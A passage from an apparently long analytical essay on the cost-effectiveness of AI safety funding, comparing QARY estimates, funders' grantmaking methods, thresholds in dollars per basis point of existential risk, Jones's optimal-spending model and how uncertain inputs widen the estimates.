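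The event ranks first because it reached about 300 people, many of them professors, for about $15 each. The centre counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. The estimate implies an average rise in relevance of about 0.05, which is what would result if one attendee in 200 switched permanently from irrelevant work to trojans. The 150 QARYs therefore depend on the equivalent of one or two people making that switch. If nobody changed their research, the event achieved nothing, and the centre can't tell from attendance whether anyone did.

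The centre estimated these shifts by asking practitioners what they believed and adjusting the answers for consistency. It calls this "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter" and recommends comparing participants' research records before and after the programme with those of a control group. The workshop would still match direct funding if its effect on people's research were 19 times smaller than estimated, but the contest would lose its lead if its benefit were less than half the estimate. Plausible disagreements about which topics matter can change a programme's value by a factor of more than 1,000.

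Cost-effectiveness at one budget is also a weak guide to spending a larger one. The social event is the cheapest source of QARYs but scales badly, while the workshop and a good prize can put more money to use. The centre therefore recommends a mix for large budgets.

The estimates for the student programmes depend more on the discount rate, because most participants won't do professional research for years. A year of research that starts eight years from now counts as 0.17 of a year today. The discount and the other adjustments in the fourth step divide the Atlas Fellowship's value by about 70 but the student group's by only about 20, since some of the group's members are already PhD students. Someone who thinks safety research will be more useful once better models exist would rate students much higher. The fellowship also had aims beyond technical research, which QARYs don't measure, and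 the modellers had not discussed its inputs with its main organisers. However, the centre gave its own summer course a poor score, so the method doesn't always favour its user's own programmes.

### Turning QARYs into basis points

These models stop at research output. To convert their results into risk, a reader has to supply an exchange rate:

risk removed per QARY = risk the whole field has removed ÷ QARYs the whole field has produced

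Some of the inputs come from *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which the forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote for the charity evaluator SoGive. He guesses that the AI safety community has lowered existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points, and that 300 to 10,000 people have worked in it for an average of three to seven years. The outer columns combine the ends of his ranges, and the middle column uses invented values between them. Each person-year counts as 10 QARYs, the value for an average scientist working on trojans.

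| | Least effective field | Middle | Most effective field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed so far | 1 basis point | 20 basis points | 200 basis points |
| Work done so far | 70,000 person-years | 10,000 person-years | 900 person-years |
| QARYs produced | 700,000 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| Microdooms per QARY | 0.00014 | 0.02 | 2.2 |
| Exceptional scientist for one year (84 QARYs) | 0.01 microdooms | 1.7 microdooms | 190 microdooms |
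| Conference workshop (360 QARYs) | 0.05 microdooms | 7 microdooms | 800 microdooms |

The outer columns differ by a factor of about 16,000. The inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes, but a factor of 100 in either direction from the middle is easy to defend. SoGive's editors suspected that the field had removed more risk than Sempere assumed, with fewer people and much shorter careers. All three corrections would move the estimate towards the right-hand column.

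Readers can also use the table to check the QARY estimates. At 10 QARYs per person-year, the workshop's 360 QARYs equal a year's work by 36 safety researchers. A reader who finds that implausible for a $110,000 workshop has reason to doubt the 360, whatever they think the field has achieved. If safety researchers are as exceptional as the scientist in the comparison, each counts as about 100 QARYs a year, so the workshop equals a year's work by fewer than four of them and every figure in microdooms falls to a tenth of its value.

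This exchange rate is an average over everything the field has done, so if returns diminish, the next QARY removes less risk than the average. A modeller who corrects for this can easily count it twice. The centre justifies its 20% annual discount mainly by arguing that research subfields grow quickly, so early work is more neglected and has more influence. A logarithmic returns curve already includes this effect. If cumulative work grows by 21% a year, as the number of technical researchers has, the curve implies that a year's delay lowers the value of a unit of work by 17%, close to the centre's 20%. Anyone who uses the discounted QARYs should therefore apply today's exchange rate to all of them, without reducing it again for later years.

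### Ten ways to estimate impact

Sempere's review compares ten methods that a funder could use. He wrote it a few years before publishing it on the forum in July 2026.

| Method | Feasible? | Recommended? | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Impossible | No | Nobody can run history twice, with and without a project |
| Shapley values | Even more impossible | No | They require many alternative histories |
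| Natural experiments | Unlikely | No | Few projects have enough participants |
| Direct estimate of the risk removed | With effort | Maybe | The result is a chain of personal guesses |
| Comparing the relative value of projects | Yes | Maybe | It takes time, and outsiders can't easily follow the reasons |
| Intermediate outputs | Yes | Yes | Papers, insights or mentoring, adjusted for quality |
| Sanity checks and thresholds | Yes | Yes | They settle the clear cases |
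| Other funders as a benchmark | Yes | Not really | Other funders have their own beliefs and constraints |
| Expert intuition | Yes | In moderation | The bar for funding stays implicit |
| Scoring rubrics | Yes | No | Twice the score doesn't mean twice the value |

He sees the appeal of estimating risk directly, because it would put every project on one scale. But he objects that the evaluator has to guess the chance of success at each step and the size of the benefit at the end. Other people may not accept those guesses, and eventually the evaluator may not trust them either. Intermediate outputs are easier to judge. If one organisation produces twice as much good research as another for the same money, a funder can prefer it without knowing how much risk a paper removes.

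Comparing programmes by their intermediate outputs works only when the outputs are of the same kind. To compare a research group with a lobbying group, a funder needs to know how many papers are worth one meeting with a minister, and Sempere concedes that this requires either relative values or an estimate of risk. QARYs, an intermediate output, have the same limit. They don't count the work of officials or campaigners, so a programme that trained them would score zero.

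His other favoured method doesn't require a precise estimate. A funder asks whether a project is clearly worse than something else it could fund, whether the organisation does anything at all, and whether its cost is absurdly high or low for what it might achieve. The last question requires only a rough price per basis point.

Using other funders as a benchmark can fail because of strategy as well as beliefs. Suppose two funders agree that project A is best but disagree about the second-best. Each would like the other to pay for A so that it can fund its own second choice, and both may wait. Two funders may also both decline a project because each assumes the other had a good reason to decline.

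### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds mostly for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its method, the S-process, is an elaborate way of comparing applications with one another. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which twelve evaluators, called recommenders, each gave every application a marginal utility function. These functions showed how valuable the next dollar would be at each level of funding, and the recommenders revised them after discussion. Tallinn gave similar functions for how much he wanted to defer to each recommender. Software then simulated how the money would be divided.

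In a simplified example, a recommender values the first $100,000 for project A at 10 units per dollar and any further money at 4, and values project B at 6 units per dollar up to $200,000. If the recommender controls $200,000, each project gets half. With $400,000, B gets its full $200,000 and A gets the rest. Doubling all the per-dollar values wouldn't change these allocations, so nobody has to decide how many basis points of risk a unit represents.

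The fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025, well above its own estimate of $10–20 million. The announcement lists the amounts but not the utility functions behind them, so an outsider can't tell how much better than the last dollar the recommenders thought the first dollar was. Different groups of recommenders made very different choices:

| Organisation | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Average of all recommenders |
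|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | 0 | 0 |
| PIBBSS (research on intelligent behaviour) | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | 0 | 0 |
| SecureBio | $754,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |

The last column comes from a simulated extra recommender whose utility functions are an equally weighted average of everyone else's. FAR AI, a safety research organisation, did best in that column, which suggests broad but moderate support. Some of the differences have other explanations. Two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI and presumably stayed out of the decision about its funding. A recommender may also give little to a good project because another has already funded it.

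The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process is meant to back projects that at least one recommender is excited about, according to its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. This suits long shots but is less suitable for projects that might backfire, because a recommender who expects harm apparently can't block a grant without persuading the others or Tallinn. In 2025 the software also favoured applicants who took part of their money as a matching pledge, which pays out only if other donors give too. This counts the other donors' money as a benefit of the pledge, which overstates the pledge's impact if they would have given anyway.

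The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small AI safety grants, spends around an hour on each, according to Sempere. That leaves no time for a model like the Center for AI Safety's, so the fund's decisions probably rest mostly on the evaluators' judgement. Sempere had wanted to use the fund as SoGive's benchmark but gave up the idea, partly because the value of its marginal grant falls steeply as its budget grows. He also thinks its record isn't great, but he bases this on unpublished research and is more sceptical than the fund about technical AI safety in general.

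### Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy, which funded Carlsmith's report and much of the forecasting research, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes its traditional aim as equalising marginal returns, which means moving money between areas until the last dollar spent in each does the same amount of good. This requires at least a relative estimate of how much good the last dollar does in each area.

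The letter doesn't provide one for AI safety. According to the letter, the organisation has no single theory of how to make AI go well and funds a range of approaches instead. It also plans to pay less attention to marginal comparisons, because many of its best grants went to organisations it had to help create. Those grants turned out to be far above its funding bar, but nobody could have compared them with other grants before the organisations existed.

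Its technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Many came from a call for proposals in early 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas, with its favourites marked and a warning that two or three others would face a high bar. Applicants began with a 300-word summary, and small grants usually needed only some further details and a short video call before a decision. The organisation said that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and was not a ranking by importance.

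New approaches to aligning superintelligence were among the high-bar areas, although the same document expressed doubt that any existing technique would keep working far beyond human level. These positions can be consistent if good proposals are rare. But for someone who thinks only work on the hard core of the problem counts, the high bar for this area matters more than anything else in the document. Some of the favoured areas, such as estimating the probability of very rare misbehaviour, do bear on that core.

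Coefficient Giving had sped up its grantmaking by September 2026. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and were on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million committed in August alone. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The organisation took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

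None of these announcements includes an estimate of how much risk a grant is expected to remove. If Coefficient Giving has such estimates for its AI grants, it hasn't published them there, so outsiders can't check whether $160 million for one organisation would reduce risk more than the same sum spread over 200 small grants. The stated reasons support spending soon but don't show which projects to choose: transformative AI may be close, more donors may arrive soon, and organisations need time to grow before they can use the money well. EA Funds (2026), which is launching a Transformative AI Fund, makes a similar argument for committing money early.

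Coefficient Giving has published more evidence about results for field-building than for any other area. One of its grantmakers argues in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that programmes that bring people into the field are underrated. In 2023 her team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. A programme or organisation that the team funded appeared in 60% of the answers, university groups in 25%, and 80,000 Hours in 20%.

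The survey is better evidence than the practitioners' guesses behind the QARY models, but it measures influence and can't show how many respondents would have entered the field anyway. It also left out people who attended a university group and then did something else. One person quoted in the post would probably have found a way into AI governance regardless, but became useful much sooner thanks to a fellowship and a grant. Under the Center for AI Safety's discount, starting a career two years sooner is worth 36% as much as adding an entire career, so a programme can do a lot of good even if it only helps people start sooner.

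The grantmaker says she has no rigorous way to compare field-building with direct research, though her team gave away over $150 million in 2025. Comparing people who barely got into a fellowship with people who barely missed it, as Sempere suggests, could supply part of the answer. MATS, a mentoring programme that Coefficient Giving has funded since 2019, takes cohorts of around 100 people and accepts 4–7% of applicants, so it rejects well over 1,000 for each cohort. By its own count, over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. If 60% of those who just missed a place also ended up in the field, the programme would have added about 20 careers per 100 places instead of 80, plus whatever it did to speed up or improve the rest.

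## What a basis point is worth paying for

A funder who knew that a grant would remove one basis point of risk would still have to decide whether the price was good. People often confuse three amounts: what the reduction costs, the most a funder with limited money should pay for it, and what it is worth to society.

Suppose a funder has $300 million and can choose among four projects that cost $100 million each and remove 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 basis points. It funds the best three. On average it pays $86 million per basis point, but the last project it funds costs $200 million per basis point, and the one it rejects would cost $400 million. Its threshold is therefore between $200 million and $400 million. If society values a basis point at $3 billion, the rejected project is still a bargain, and the funder rejects it only because it has run out of money.

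In the logarithmic model described earlier, one more career averts 16 microdooms when the field has 1,100 people. If a career costs $10 million in salary, computing and overheads (an invented figure), averting a basis point of risk costs about $63 million. With 3,000 people in the field, it costs about $170 million.

### What funders said they would pay

In November 2021, Linch Zhang asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how much effective altruist funders should pay to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, or one basis point. He thought they should fund work that costs about $100 million per basis point if the estimate is robust, and he leaned towards paying $300 million for urgent work. At $1 billion, he leaned against funding the work but thought research and seed money were worthwhile. He opposed anything that cost far more than $10 billion per basis point.

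Zhang started from a project that people had recently come to consider worth funding and worked out the price per basis point it implied. He then adjusted for his possible optimism about the project and for the chance that the movement would have more money later. A friend of his instead divided all the available money by all the remaining risk and corrected for the difference between average and marginal projects. This method gave a slightly lower price, but it assumes the money would be enough to remove all the risk.

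Another respondent asked how much higher existential risk over the next century would be if the movement, which then had roughly $50 billion, lost some of that money. The last column of the table divides each loss by the added risk.

| Money lost | Estimated risk | Dollars per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | |
| $2 billion | 10.13% | $154 million |
| $5 billion | 10.35% | $143 million |
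| $10 billion | 10.8% | $125 million |
| $20 billion | 12% | $100 million |
| $50 billion | 17% | $71 million |

The respondent used $154 million as the threshold because it applies to the last dollars the movement would spend. The average over the whole $50 billion is less than half that, because the movement would fund the best projects first.

The framing also affected the answers. One person began with $50 million, the price at which they felt comfortable saying money could buy a basis point. After deciding that they would not take $100 million from existing organisations in exchange for one basis point, they revised their answer to $25 million for well-directed money and $50 million for typical grants. Someone else gave a gut estimate of $1 billion, partly because the movement seemed to have plenty of money and few ways to spend it well.

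Another estimate, $34–340 million, came from assuming that the Long-Term Future Fund's grants do 10 to 100 times as much good as global health charities. Its author called the method wrong because it assumes the cost-effectiveness it is meant to estimate.

A threshold is harder to apply to small grants. Zhang agreed that $100,000 for a thousandth of a basis point is the same price as $100 million for a whole one, but he didn't know how anyone could robustly estimate so small an effect. The time spent finding and checking such a project could also cost more than the grant.

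In September 2022, Zhang wrote that his numbers were off-the-cuff and that he worried about people basing large decisions on them. He had also come to see more reasons to raise the price than to lower it. Since then, the movement has lost Bankman-Fried's fortune, while Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety have risen about sixfold in two years. If returns are logarithmic, the next basis point costs more as total work grows, so a funder whose budget is growing should expect to pay more than the 2021 thresholds.

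### Open Philanthropy's last dollar

Open Philanthropy's best-known figure implies a cost of about $20 billion per basis point, 200 times Zhang's $100 million. Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, said in a January 2021 podcast interview that the organisation had estimated a cost of about $200 trillion per world saved, and a basis point is a ten-thousandth of a world. *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (Eevee, 2021) describes the interview as being about how to take big ideas seriously without staking everything on philosophical arguments that might be wrong.

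The $200 trillion is the estimated cost of reducing risk through one kind of project, research that would speed up the response to new pathogens. It is not what Open Philanthropy thought the world was worth. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much good its last dollar could do after it had funded everything better. Cotra said that the estimate was meant to be conservative and that work on AI risk seemed more cost-effective.

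The figure can therefore justify rejecting a project but not accepting one. If a project costs $50 billion per basis point, the money should go to the pathogen research instead. A project that costs $5 billion per basis point beats the pathogen research but might still be much worse than other uses of the money. Zhang similarly asked why a lower bound on the value of the last dollar was useful. The best reply was that it showed longtermist work could absorb a lot of money at a price that people who care about future generations should accept.

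People who count only those alive today might not accept paying $20 billion per basis point. If a basis point saves 800,000 lives on average, that comes to $25,000 per life, about five times what GiveWell's best charities need to save one.

Coefficient Giving's 2026 announcements don't revise the figure.

### The price in the case for strong longtermism

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimated the cost of reducing AI risk to compare it with malaria nets. They assumed, very cautiously in their view, that the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at least as bad as extinction is 0.1% over the coming century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove 1% of that risk. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of 0.001 percentage points, or a tenth of a basis point, so a basis point would cost at most $10 billion.

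They say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" for such estimates. The critique *against longtermism* quotes an earlier draft in which the same 0.001% appears after the word "Suppose", so the two-step derivation may have come after the number.

The price per basis point also depends heavily on the baseline risk, for which Greaves and MacAskill cite expert estimates of 1–10%. If $1 billion still removes 1% of that risk, their price is $1 billion per basis point at a baseline of 1% and $100 million at 10%. The lower price meets Zhang's threshold, even though the research is no more effective.

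The best-supported prices per basis point are for dangers other than AI. Detecting the remaining large asteroids would cost up to $1.2 billion, but such an asteroid has only a 1 in 150 million chance of hitting Earth in the next 100 years, and detection would remove only a small part of the extinction risk. The price is therefore about $36 quadrillion per basis point. Nobody could buy a whole basis point this way, because asteroids don't pose that much risk, but the price is still a reason not to fund only the risks that funders can measure well.

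### What a basis point is worth to people alive now

Some people answered Zhang's question by estimating what a basis point is worth. One multiplied 7 billion people by 0.01% and by $5,000, the rough cost of saving a life through global health charities, and got $3.5 billion. *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* includes a similar calculation that gives $2.34 billion, which implies about $3,000 per life. If a basis point costs more than this, someone who counts only people alive today would do better to give to malaria nets.

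Such a person also has no special reason to focus on extinction. The same post assumes a 40% chance of nuclear war in the next 100 years, with 5 billion deaths on average. If $25 billion reduced that risk by a relative 1%, it would save one life per $1,250, even though such a war would usually leave survivors who could rebuild.

Governments value their citizens' lives at far more than $5,000. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use the method that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution. Agencies estimate how much people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, then divide that amount by the reduction in risk to get the value of a statistical life. If people will pay $1,000 each to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, that value is $10 million.

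Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They propose measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they expect these to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That is at most $40 billion per basis point. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would bring the cost down to at most $8 billion per basis point.

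To value the benefit, they

1. multiply 0.1 percentage points by 5/9, the least share of humanity such a catastrophe would kill, to get each American's reduction in risk,
2. multiply that by 330 million people, which gives about 181,500 American lives,
3. value each life at $7 million, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion,
4. discount by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.

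About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans alive today, so the measures are worth $517 billion to them alone, or about $52 billion per basis point. With the preferred estimate of the risk reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

The weakest step is the estimate that the measures would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. That restates the estimate without giving evidence for it. The conclusion also depends on how governments value life. If a year of healthy life is worth $100,000, the measures are worth $412 billion, barely more than their cost. At $50,000 a year, which US health analysts often use, the package as a whole would fail a cost-benefit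 test, although Shulman and Thornley think many of its parts would still pass.

Their price is a poor guide to alignment research because they attribute about 94% of the itemised costs to biosecurity and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance together.

They chose not to count future generations fully because they think no democracy would accept the result. With the 10²⁴ future beings of Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, a basis point is worth 10²⁰ lives, and a government that believed this would have to cut pensions, medical care and much else for tiny reductions in risk. Zhang's forum thread contains a milder version of the same problem. One respondent valued a basis point at

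0.0001 × N × X / d

where N is the population, X is the yearly value of a life and d is a discount rate. With 10 billion people, $10,000 a year and a 3% rate, this gives $333 billion. At a rate of 0.01% it gives $100 trillion, which is about a year of the whole world's output.

William MacAskill made a simpler version of the government argument at a forum event, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). He estimated US willingness to pay at over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country, or more than $100 billion per basis point. He did not expect governments to spend that much.

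### Jones's model of optimal spending

These calculations all assess whether a given project is worth its price. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers how large the whole budget should be. Jones, a Stanford economist, starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

In the model, a typical person has income y, spends x on reducing AI risk and consumes the rest, c = y − x. The danger arrives once, after T years. The person chooses x to maximise

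u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u is the benefit of consumption, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, V is the value of the rest of the person's life and β is a discount factor. The best x is the point where giving up another dollar of consumption costs as much as the added chance of survival is worth. In the main version, future generations count for nothing.

This function links spending to risk:

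δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, which Jones sets at 1%, and φ is the share of it that spending can remove, which he sets at half. The effectiveness parameter α is hard to judge directly, so he asks what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem. He calls this fraction ξ and sets it at 0.5. The first year of such spending would then remove 25 basis points, and a second year another 12.5.

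Nobody has measured ξ, and Jones offers no data for it. He tries values from 0 to 0.99 instead. These are some of his results, with a value of $10 million per life and a danger ten years away:

| Case | Best spending each year, share of GDP | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 33 basis points |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 11 basis points |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 7 basis points |
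| A year of GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 7 basis points |
| Future generations count as much as two more present ones | 29.5% | 44 basis points |

The best spending is zero when, roughly,

ξ × T × W < 1

where W is the value of eliminating the removable risk, as a share of one year's GDP. In the baseline W is 60%, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It falls below 1 if the initial risk is 0.1%, if only a tenth of the risk is removable, or if a year of GDP removes only a tenth of the removable risk.

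Jones also drew 10 million random combinations of inputs, with the initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the draws and zero in a third of them. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the proportion of draws where it was zero fell to about 13%.

These shares look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, using his figure of $85,000 a year for GDP per person. But he values avoiding the entire 1% risk at $100,000 per person, and the spending removes only a third of it. The likely cause is that the formula counts ten years of spending when it calculates the reduction in risk, but weighs that benefit against only one year of lost consumption.

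If the cost also covers ten years, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. The initial risk would have to be above roughly 2.4% to justify any spending. At Carlsmith's original 5%, with half of that risk removable, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. People who put the risk that high can still accept Jones's broad conclusion, but it doesn't follow from a risk of 1%. The figures in the table come from the March 2025 working paper. Jones repeats the claim that at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases in the abstract of the later book chapter.

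The assumed effectiveness of spending matters even more than the units. Jones's baseline implies that the first basis point costs about $800 billion, thousands of times more than the funders thought they were paying. If Greaves and MacAskill's cautious $10 billion is right, then at $10 million per life, the first basis points are worth about 33 times their cost, counting only the benefit to Americans. Jones's function is almost straight at the start, so the first billion dollars buys about as much safety as the hundredth. On a logarithmic curve, the first billion would buy much more than the hundredth, which strengthens the case for modest spending and weakens the case for spending several percent of GDP.

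*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) compares Jones's shares with actual spending. It puts global spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. The 2024 figure seems low, since Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million that year. The problem with the units also affects the multiple.

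Another objection, from a commenter, is that Jones's method values a life at $10 million and so justifies spending 2,000 times as much per life saved as GiveWell's charities need. The post's author replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, who already use that value for their own citizens. This is a fair defence of the method for a finance ministry, but not for a donor who could send the money abroad.

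### The amounts side by side

The table converts everything to dollars per basis point. The catastrophes and periods differ, and Shulman and Thornley's includes events that humanity would survive.

| Source | What the amount describes | Dollars per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic model, 1,100 people, $10 million per career | Cost of alignment research | $63 million |
| Greaves and MacAskill | Cost of AI safety and policy work | at most $10 billion |
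| Open Philanthropy, 2021 | Cautious estimate of what its last dollar buys | $20 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley | Cost of measures mostly against pandemics | $8 billion; at most $40 billion |
| Jones, baseline | Assumed cost of the first reduction in AI risk | about $800 billion |
| Zhang, 2021 | Funders' threshold | $100 million; $300 million if urgent |
| Others who answered Zhang | Funders' threshold | $25 million to $1 billion |
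| Global health prices | Worth to people alive now, worldwide | $2.3–3.5 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, low values | Worth to Americans alive now | $52 billion |
| Value of $10 million per life, as in Jones | Worth to Americans | $330 billion |
| Forum formula with discounting | Worth to present and future people | $70 billion to $100 trillion |

An alignment programme that removed a basis point for $1 billion would be too expensive for most of the funders who answered Zhang. It would still save present lives more cheaply than malaria nets, and the US government would get benefits worth at least 50 times the cost by its own accounting. Zhang advised paying for early research on projects in this range, because governments or new donors might later fund the rest. This works best when outsiders can understand and check the argument for the project, but estimates of what alignment research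 achieves are still hard to check.

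## How much the assumptions move the answer, and what can be checked

The example project for the general identity removed 1 basis point of risk, given a baseline of 10%, a 20% share of it addressed, 8 percentage points of added chance, 25% adoption and 25% effectiveness. A reasonable person could change any of these inputs by a factor of three. Suppose a modeller is 90% sure that each input lies within that factor, so that the baseline is between 3.3% and 30% and adoption is between 8% and 75%, and gives each input a lognormal distribution, which makes an estimate three times too high as likely as one three times too low.

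If the five errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the 90% range for the product is 3^√5, or about 12 times either way. If all five always err in the same direction, none cancel, and the range is 3⁵, or 243 times either way.

| How the errors are related | Median | 90% range in basis points | Mean, ignoring the 100% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 0.09 to 12 | 3 |
| Each pair has a correlation of 0.3 | 1 | 0.03 to 38 | 12 |
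| All five move together | 1 | 0.004 to 243 | 264 |

The mean is above the median because the high values are much further above 1 than the low values are below it. If the errors are independent, fewer than a quarter of the draws reach the mean, and the top 5% contribute about two-fifths of it. A funder who maximises expected value should use the mean, and so would pay three times as much for this project as a funder who used the median, because of high-value outcomes that are unlikely to occur.

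The mean of 264 basis points is partly an artefact of the lognormal distribution, which has no upper limit. A probability can't exceed 100%, and a project that starts from a 30% chance of a solution can't add more than 70 percentage points. The inputs at the top of the 90% range (30%, 60%, 24 points, 75% and 75%) are within these limits, but beyond that range adoption and effectiveness soon reach 100%. Applying the limits lowers this mean to about 70 basis points, while the mean for independent errors stays close to 3.

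### Where informed people disagree most

In practice, the inputs are not equally uncertain. The table ranks them by the gap between figures from earlier sections.

| Input | Low and high ends | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk by 2100 | 0.12% for the median sceptic and 20% for the median concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration | 170 |
| Difficulty | under 3 microdooms from the next researcher if alignment is 1% or 99% likely to succeed, 66 if it is 50% likely | 25 |
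| Sign | 55% or 90% of a project's effects are good, in Duffy's cases | 8, if harms are as large as benefits |
| Timing | 36% or nearly 100% chance that a four-year project finishes in time | 3 |
| Adoption | 50% or 75% chance that companies accept a safety cost above 1% of their resources, from the *AI 2040* authors' odds | 1.5 |

The baseline moves the answer most, although it is also the input that researchers have measured best. Difficulty could be just as uncertain, since nobody has surveyed people on how much a researcher adds, and the highest and lowest estimates of risk removed per unit of research differed by a factor of 16,000. The ratio for adoption is probably too small, because it comes from five people who wrote a scenario together. In measurements of safety methods, some reduced a model's ability only slightly, while others took several times the normal running time.

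The sign is different because it can reverse the answer, and no change to the other inputs will fix that.

Leaving the sign aside, suppose the two ends of each row mark a 90% range, and the share addressed and effectiveness are still uncertain by a factor of three either way. The project's 90% range then extends a factor of about 31 either side of the central estimate. Learning the true baseline would reduce that factor to 10, while learning the true chance of adoption would hardly change it. If every input were uncertain by a factor of three, learning the true value of any one would reduce the project's factor only from 12 to 9.

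### Inputs that move together

Hard alignment, a high alignment tax and short timelines may well go together. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the hard one, the baseline is 18%, the project adds only 2 points to the chance of a timely solution, and developers adopt the result with probability 10%. In the easy one, the baseline is 2%, the project adds 14 points, and the adoption probability is 40%.

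The averages are 10%, 8 points and 25%, as in the original example, so multiplying them gives 1 basis point. But the project removes 0.18 basis points of risk in the hard world and 0.56 in the easy one, an average of 0.37. Multiplying the averages overstates the reduction because the risk is concentrated where research and adoption are least likely to succeed.

Averaging before multiplying can also make the estimate too low, as in the earlier example where one world had all of the project's added chance of success and all of the adoption. To avoid both errors, a modeller has to multiply within each world and then average the results.

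Some evidence suggests that people's estimates of different inputs are connected. McCaslin and colleagues noticed in their interviews that people who saw more risk tended to expect AI sooner, though they had not asked directly about timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants in the 2022 tournament who gave higher estimates for AI risk also gave higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, suggested in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that this pattern may come from differing beliefs about how fragile the world is.

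If that is right, a pessimist will give a high baseline risk and low chances of success and adoption. The high baseline raises the product, while the low chances reduce it. In the lognormal example, if the baseline always moves in the opposite direction from the other two and the remaining inputs stay independent, the 90% range is 0.15 to 6.7 basis points, narrower than with independent errors.

The 243-fold range requires a less natural combination, in which someone overestimates the danger, researchers' ability to deal with it and developers' willingness to cooperate, all at once. A modeller who wants a project to look good might do that, so the widest range is better treated as an allowance for bias than as a description of the world.

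### Decisions that survive the range

A wide range of estimates matters only if it changes what someone should do. The table shows the smallest reduction in catastrophe risk that would justify the project if it costs $50 million, using the thresholds from the previous section.

| Decision | Smallest reduction that justifies $50 million | With independent errors | With all errors together |
|---|---|---|---|
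| A US government cost-benefit test at Shulman and Thornley's low values | 0.001 basis points | passes throughout | passes throughout |
| Better than malaria nets, counting only people alive now | 0.01 to 0.02 basis points | passes throughout | fails at the low end |
| Zhang's $100 million per basis point | 0.5 basis points | passes in 68% of draws | passes in 58% of draws |

The government's decision is therefore the easiest, although governments are the least likely to use these models. The funder's decision is the most sensitive to the assumptions, because its threshold is close to the central estimate. A funder that spends well has many projects near its threshold, so it will often face such decisions.

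Whether the project is better value than malaria nets depends on whose risk estimate is used. With the median sceptic's baseline risk of 0.12%, the project removes 0.012 basis points of risk at $4.2 billion per basis point, which is slightly worse value than the nets. If the project increases risk instead of reducing it, none of these decisions would be right.

Choosing between two alignment projects is easier, because they share some inputs. Suppose two projects have the same baseline, adoption and effectiveness, but independent errors in the share they address and in the chance they add. If one project's central estimate is twice the other's, it has a 70% chance of being better. If its estimate is ten times the other's, the chance is 96%. If the projects shared no inputs, these chances would be 63% and 86%. So a twofold lead is only weak evidence that a project is better, even when the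 projects share inputs.

Karger thought that forecasters whose estimates differ by a factor of ten might still support the same policies, such as legal liability for AI systems. He had not tested this, but he regarded it as the optimistic reading of the tournament, where debate changed few minds.

### Adjusting rough estimates towards a prior

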